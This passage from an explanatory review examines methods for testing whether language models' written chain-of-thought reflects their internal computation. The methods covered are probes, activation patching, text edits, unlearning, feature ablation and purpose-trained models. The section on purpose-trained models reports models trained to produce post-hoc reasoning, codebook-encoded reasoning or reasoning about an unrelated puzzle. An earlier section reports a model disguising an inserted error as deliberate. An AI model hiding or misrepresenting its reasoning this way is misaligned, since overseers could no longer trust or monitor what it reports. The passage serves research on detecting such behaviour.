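The 61.9% figure is not a rate of faithfulness, because a model that works out 7.2% internally and writes it down two sentences later would count as out of step in between, even if its account of the calculation was accurate. On controlled arithmetic problems, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026) found that models had not worked out the answer by the time they finished reading the question, but computed the intermediate results as they wrote. This fits the contrast Boppana and colleagues found between recall and multi-step problems.

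### A readable answer may not be a used one

A probe can find information that the network holds but doesn't use, just as some of the chip's transistors happened to track a pixel's brightness. A probe may also predict a choice that the model hasn't made yet. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and used the probe's answer. This kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. The answer was therefore predictable early on, but R1 might still have needed to do more work before giving it.

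To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, did this with chains of two to six lookups in a list of made-up facts. Suppose the list says that the guardian of Blick is Grunkum and the rival of Grunkum is Tovel. Asked for the rival of Blick's guardian, the model writes "Grunkum", then "Tovel". Their patching test works like this:

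1. They change one fact in the list, so that the guardian of Blick is now Marn, and run the model on the altered list.
2. They save the activations from the place where the model writes "Marn".
3. They return to the original list and insert those activations where the model had written "Grunkum".
4. They let the model finish. The list also says that the rival of Marn is Pesk, so if the model is using this step, it should answer "Pesk".

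Checking for a known target answer is stricter than checking whether the answer changes, because an edit that merely confused the model would be unlikely to produce "Pesk". For comparison, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane ran an ordinary text test on the same problems. They replaced "Grunkum" with "Marn" in the model's reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The table shows how often each method produced the target answer.

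| Model | Activations patched | Text edited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 76.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.8% | 67.6% |

In a step-by-step comparison of the two methods on Qwen3-4B, the text test scored 11.4 percentage points higher. For 111 steps, only the text edit produced the target answer, while for 14 steps only the patch did. The gap was 20.2 points on problems with two lookups and 6.6 on those with six. Patching the same activations into a random position produced the target only 11.3% of the time, and patching after the model had answered never did.

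Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text tests overstate how often a model depends on its written steps, and that researchers should treat the tests' scores as upper bounds. That may be right for short problems. A model can do two lookups internally more easily than six, and it might follow an edited name just because the name is now in the text.

But this conclusion relies on patching as the correct measure, and patching can also miss real dependence. The researchers changed activations at one layer at a time, so earlier layers still held a record of "Grunkum" that later tokens could use. When they patched the fact in the original list, which the model needs to solve the problem, the model gave the target answer only 83% of the time. So patching seems to fail about one time in six even when the answer depends on the information. The text test's 88.2% is higher than patching's apparent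 maximum of 83%, which suggests that part of the gap comes from incomplete patching.

The smaller model's results also complicate the claim that reasoning matters more on harder questions. Its patching score fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six, whereas the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. Jia and Mu found the opposite trend with a text test on ordinary questions. However, the smaller model's results come only from the 120 of 250 problems it solved in the required format, and both models are small members of the same family.

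### When the edit changes the mechanism

Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) found in *Schrödinger’s CoT* that the disagreement can also go the other way. They had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in steps. To add 435 to 111, for example, it wrote 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. They standardised 256 such chains and edited one number at a time. If they changed the second sum to start with 611, a model using that number should write 641.

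The model followed the edit 39.3% of the time on average, but only 21.1% of the time for the second sum. Researchers using a corruption test would usually conclude from this that the model mostly ignored its written working.

Kang and colleagues suspected that the model normally used the number but stopped relying on it once it looked wrong. They tested this by controlling the network's *attention*, the process that determines how much it draws on each earlier token. They recorded attention patterns from 20 other addition problems with no edits, then imposed those patterns on the edited runs. The model then followed the edited number 73.3% of the time. It did so only 14.7% of the time when they imposed patterns recorded from edited problems, so the increase didn't come simply from fixing the attention in place.

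They also patched the edited number into different layers. Patches between layers 5 and 19 mostly changed the result, while earlier and later ones mostly didn't. One explanation is that the early layers check whether the text makes sense, so a change made after that check goes undetected.

When the researchers let the model keep writing after an edit, it openly corrected the mistake in 44 of the 60 continuations they labelled by hand. In two, it carried the mistake through to a wrong answer. In eight, it reasoned with the mistake but still gave the right answer, and in the other six it added a step that made the mistake look deliberate. In one of those six, the model was adding 175 to 252 and was about to add 100, which the edit changed to 500. It then wrote "252 + 500 - 325", which gives the right total.

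Kang and colleagues argue that an intervention can change the mechanism it is supposed to measure. A model might rely on a step in the original run but stop relying on it once someone edits that step. Self-repair inside networks raises a similar problem, but it usually occurs after a researcher disables a component, whereas here changing one digit was enough.

Their objection also applies to their own experiment, since a network forced to use attention patterns from other problems is in an unusual state too. The 73.3% result shows that the model *can* calculate from the written number when it attends to that number normally, but not how often it depended on the number in the original run. The clearest results also come from one step in one format, and the effect was weaker in most other steps.

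Internal edits can also mislead in the opposite direction. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a representation that the network doesn't normally use activated a dormant pathway and altered the output. A researcher who saw only the altered output might wrongly conclude that the network normally uses that representation.

Text edits had more effect than patches in the lookup problems but less effect than mid-layer patches in the addition problems, perhaps because the errors in the addition problems were easier to detect. The number 611 is obviously wrong just after the model has written 511, whereas a made-up name such as "Marn" looks as plausible as "Grunkum" unless the model checks the list again. So text tests may overstate dependence when the model accepts a plausible falsehood and understate it when the model detects an obvious one. If so, text-test scores aren't reliable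 as upper bounds in general.

### Removing the knowledge behind a step

Unlearning avoids some of these problems because there is no edited text for the model to notice. Tutek and colleagues adjusted only one set of weights in each feed-forward layer, where earlier research suggested that models store facts, and unlearned each written step separately. They first checked that the step had become less likely:

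Efficacy = (probability of the step before − probability after) ÷ probability before

For instance, if the probability of the TV multiplication fell from 0.50 to 0.28, the efficacy would be 0.44. They didn't aim for an efficacy of 1, because making the step impossible would probably damage the model's ability to write fluently. They also checked whether the model still gave the same answers to 20 other questions from the same set, and whether its general accuracy on MMLU had changed.

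For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, the average efficacy was 43.2%. The retraining seems to have been quite selective, since the model kept 98.3% of its answers to the other questions and its accuracy on MMLU fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%.

Tutek and colleagues report that unlearning a single step frequently changed the model's answer. When the retrained models reasoned in writing again, their new chains often argued for a different answer. But the steps that mattered most by this test weren't the ones people found most plausible as explanations, so reading a chain is a poor way to guess which steps are important.

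Zaman and Srivastava's formal definition limits the test to questions where the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. This excludes questions where reasoning changes the answer, which are the clearest cases of a model needing its text. The test checks whether a written step reflects knowledge that the model also uses when it answers immediately.

The retraining may also have side effects. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), later researchers found that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text could also change the scores substantially. Unchanged answers to 20 other questions don't rule this out, because the tested answer may be easier to disturb. A better control would be to unlearn an unrelated sentence of the same length and see whether the answer to the same question changes.

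### Removing shared concepts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tried to find out whether a model's reasoned answer and its immediate answer rely on the same concepts. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal state down into a small number of active features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. They ran each question with and without written reasoning and noted which features were active in both runs when the model was about to answer. Then they removed those shared features from the run without reasoning and measured the effect:

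Δp = P(answer with all features) − P(answer with shared features removed)

The researchers tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters on maths, logic and science questions. Removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability nearly as much as removing an equal number of the most strongly active features. Removing as many randomly chosen unshared features had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the overall size of the change.

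But the amount of overlap between the two runs barely predicted how much the shared features mattered. Among questions with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median Δp, compared with 50% expected by chance. Finding the same concepts in both runs is therefore weak evidence about what drives the answer. In individual examples, some influential concepts never appeared in the written reasoning, and some of what the model wrote didn't match any of its most active concepts.

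Wang and colleagues treat a high Δp as evidence of faithfulness, but post-hoc reasoning could produce one too. Suppose a model reaches D immediately and then writes out the multiplication to justify it. The same concepts may well be active in both runs, and removing them would make D less likely. Like the unlearning test, the study includes only questions where the two answers agree. It provides good evidence that the two answers share an internal basis, but not that the written text helped produce either one.

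### Models whose reasoning is known

To judge any of these methods, it helps to have cases where the truth is known, as when Mah and colleagues simulated the effects of strokes. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* describes versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained to reason in particular ways on three kinds of puzzle:

- **Post-hoc reasoning.** The prompt contained the answer, and the model learned to write the usual reasoning anyway.
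- **Encoded reasoning.** The model learned to write its reasoning with numbers and key words replaced according to a fixed codebook.
- **Internalised reasoning.** The model learned to write reasoning about a different puzzle and then give the right answer.

The researchers then removed each chain, reworded it or replaced it with an irrelevant one of the same length. They report that these three tests identified the problems and distinguished them from one another. To measure the effect of removing the chain, they used this score, where p₁ is the answer's probability with the chain and p₀ is its probability without it:

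Necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) ÷ −(log p₁ + log p₀)

If the probability of D is 0.97 with the reasoning and 0.22 without it, the score is 0.96. If the probability without the reasoning is 0.90, the score is still 0.55, even though the reasoning raised the probability by only 7 percentage points. A middling score can come from a very small effect when the model is almost certain with or without the reasoning. The researchers compared each trained model with a healthy baseline, which is safer than interpreting the raw scores.

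These are useful positive controls but extreme cases. A model that can read the answer in its prompt still has it after someone deletes the reasoning, so any reasonable removal test should detect such a model. Detecting a model that has partly settled on an answer, or one that uses a subtle code, would be much harder.

Results were worse when the task was to tell a true reason from a false one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, gave two copies of a model different false beliefs that led to the same answer. For example, one copy has Berlin as the capital of France and the other has London. Both answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only for the first copy. For that copy, a good test should score the Berlin explanation higher than one that mentions London.

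They tried this with Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on fact-checking, analogies, counting and questions that required several facts. The tests included truncation, corruption, paraphrase and filler tokens. All of them often did no better than a random baseline. Tests that measured changes in probability did better than those with only a yes-or-no result, probably in part because a yes-or-no test often gives both explanations the same score.

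This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the tests as general measures of faithfulness, but less of one for anyone who uses them to test dependence. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava changed the models' beliefs by adding false statements to the prompt, and they supplied the explanations themselves. If the prompt states that Berlin is the capital, the model may not need any explanation to answer "no". Cutting or corrupting either explanation would then have little effect, so the tests couldn't distinguish them. The tests might do better on long calculations that the model wrote itself.

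Other benchmarks rely on human judgement. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen et al., 2026) evaluated eleven methods for detecting unfaithful reasoning and found that detection was harder in subjects that require a lot of knowledge and with more advanced models. Experts labelled the chains, but they can't observe a model's internal process directly, so their labels are a weaker standard than reasoning deliberately built into a model.

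### Converging evidence

Neuropsychologists deal with imperfect methods by looking for cases where several agree. Imaging shows that part of the left fusiform gyrus is active when people read. Damage there can cause pure alexia, and electrical stimulation of the area can temporarily disrupt reading. Each finding has its own weakness. The activity might not be necessary for reading, a stroke may also have damaged neighbouring tissue, and the current may spread to connected regions. But three methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to implicate the same area by coincidence.

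Probes are the closest equivalent to imaging, because they detect information without changing anything. Patching is more like stimulation, because researchers introduce a signal and check for a particular result. Deleting text, removing features and unlearning are closer to lesions.

Agreement between methods is much stronger evidence when they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Suppose two methods each give the wrong result 20% of the time. Both will be wrong in 4% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 20% if the same flaw causes all the errors.

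Li and colleagues checked their logit lens against two other ways of reading a network's internal state. A *tuned lens*, a version of the logit lens with some extra training, agreed with it at least 99.2% of the time, but the two methods work in nearly the same way, which makes the agreement less impressive. Patchscopes, which inserts the internal state into a separate prompt and has the model decode it, agreed with the logit lens on about 75% of steps. The logit lens hardly ever detected an answer that Patchscopes missed, so it seems to be a conservative measure.

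Text tests often disagree even with one another. Sun and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which text tests gave the same chains different labels and reached different conclusions from weight-based tests. Tests that disagree may both be right. In the TV problem, a probe might read D from the start, while changing 24% to 20% in the text still moves the answer to 6%. The model may have had an early guess that its written calculation could override.

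Suppose instead that the model does no better than chance without reasoning, that a probe can't find D until the multiplication appears, and that patching in the activations for 20% moves the answer to 6%. These results have different weaknesses, so together they would be much stronger evidence than a text edit alone that the model used the written 24%.
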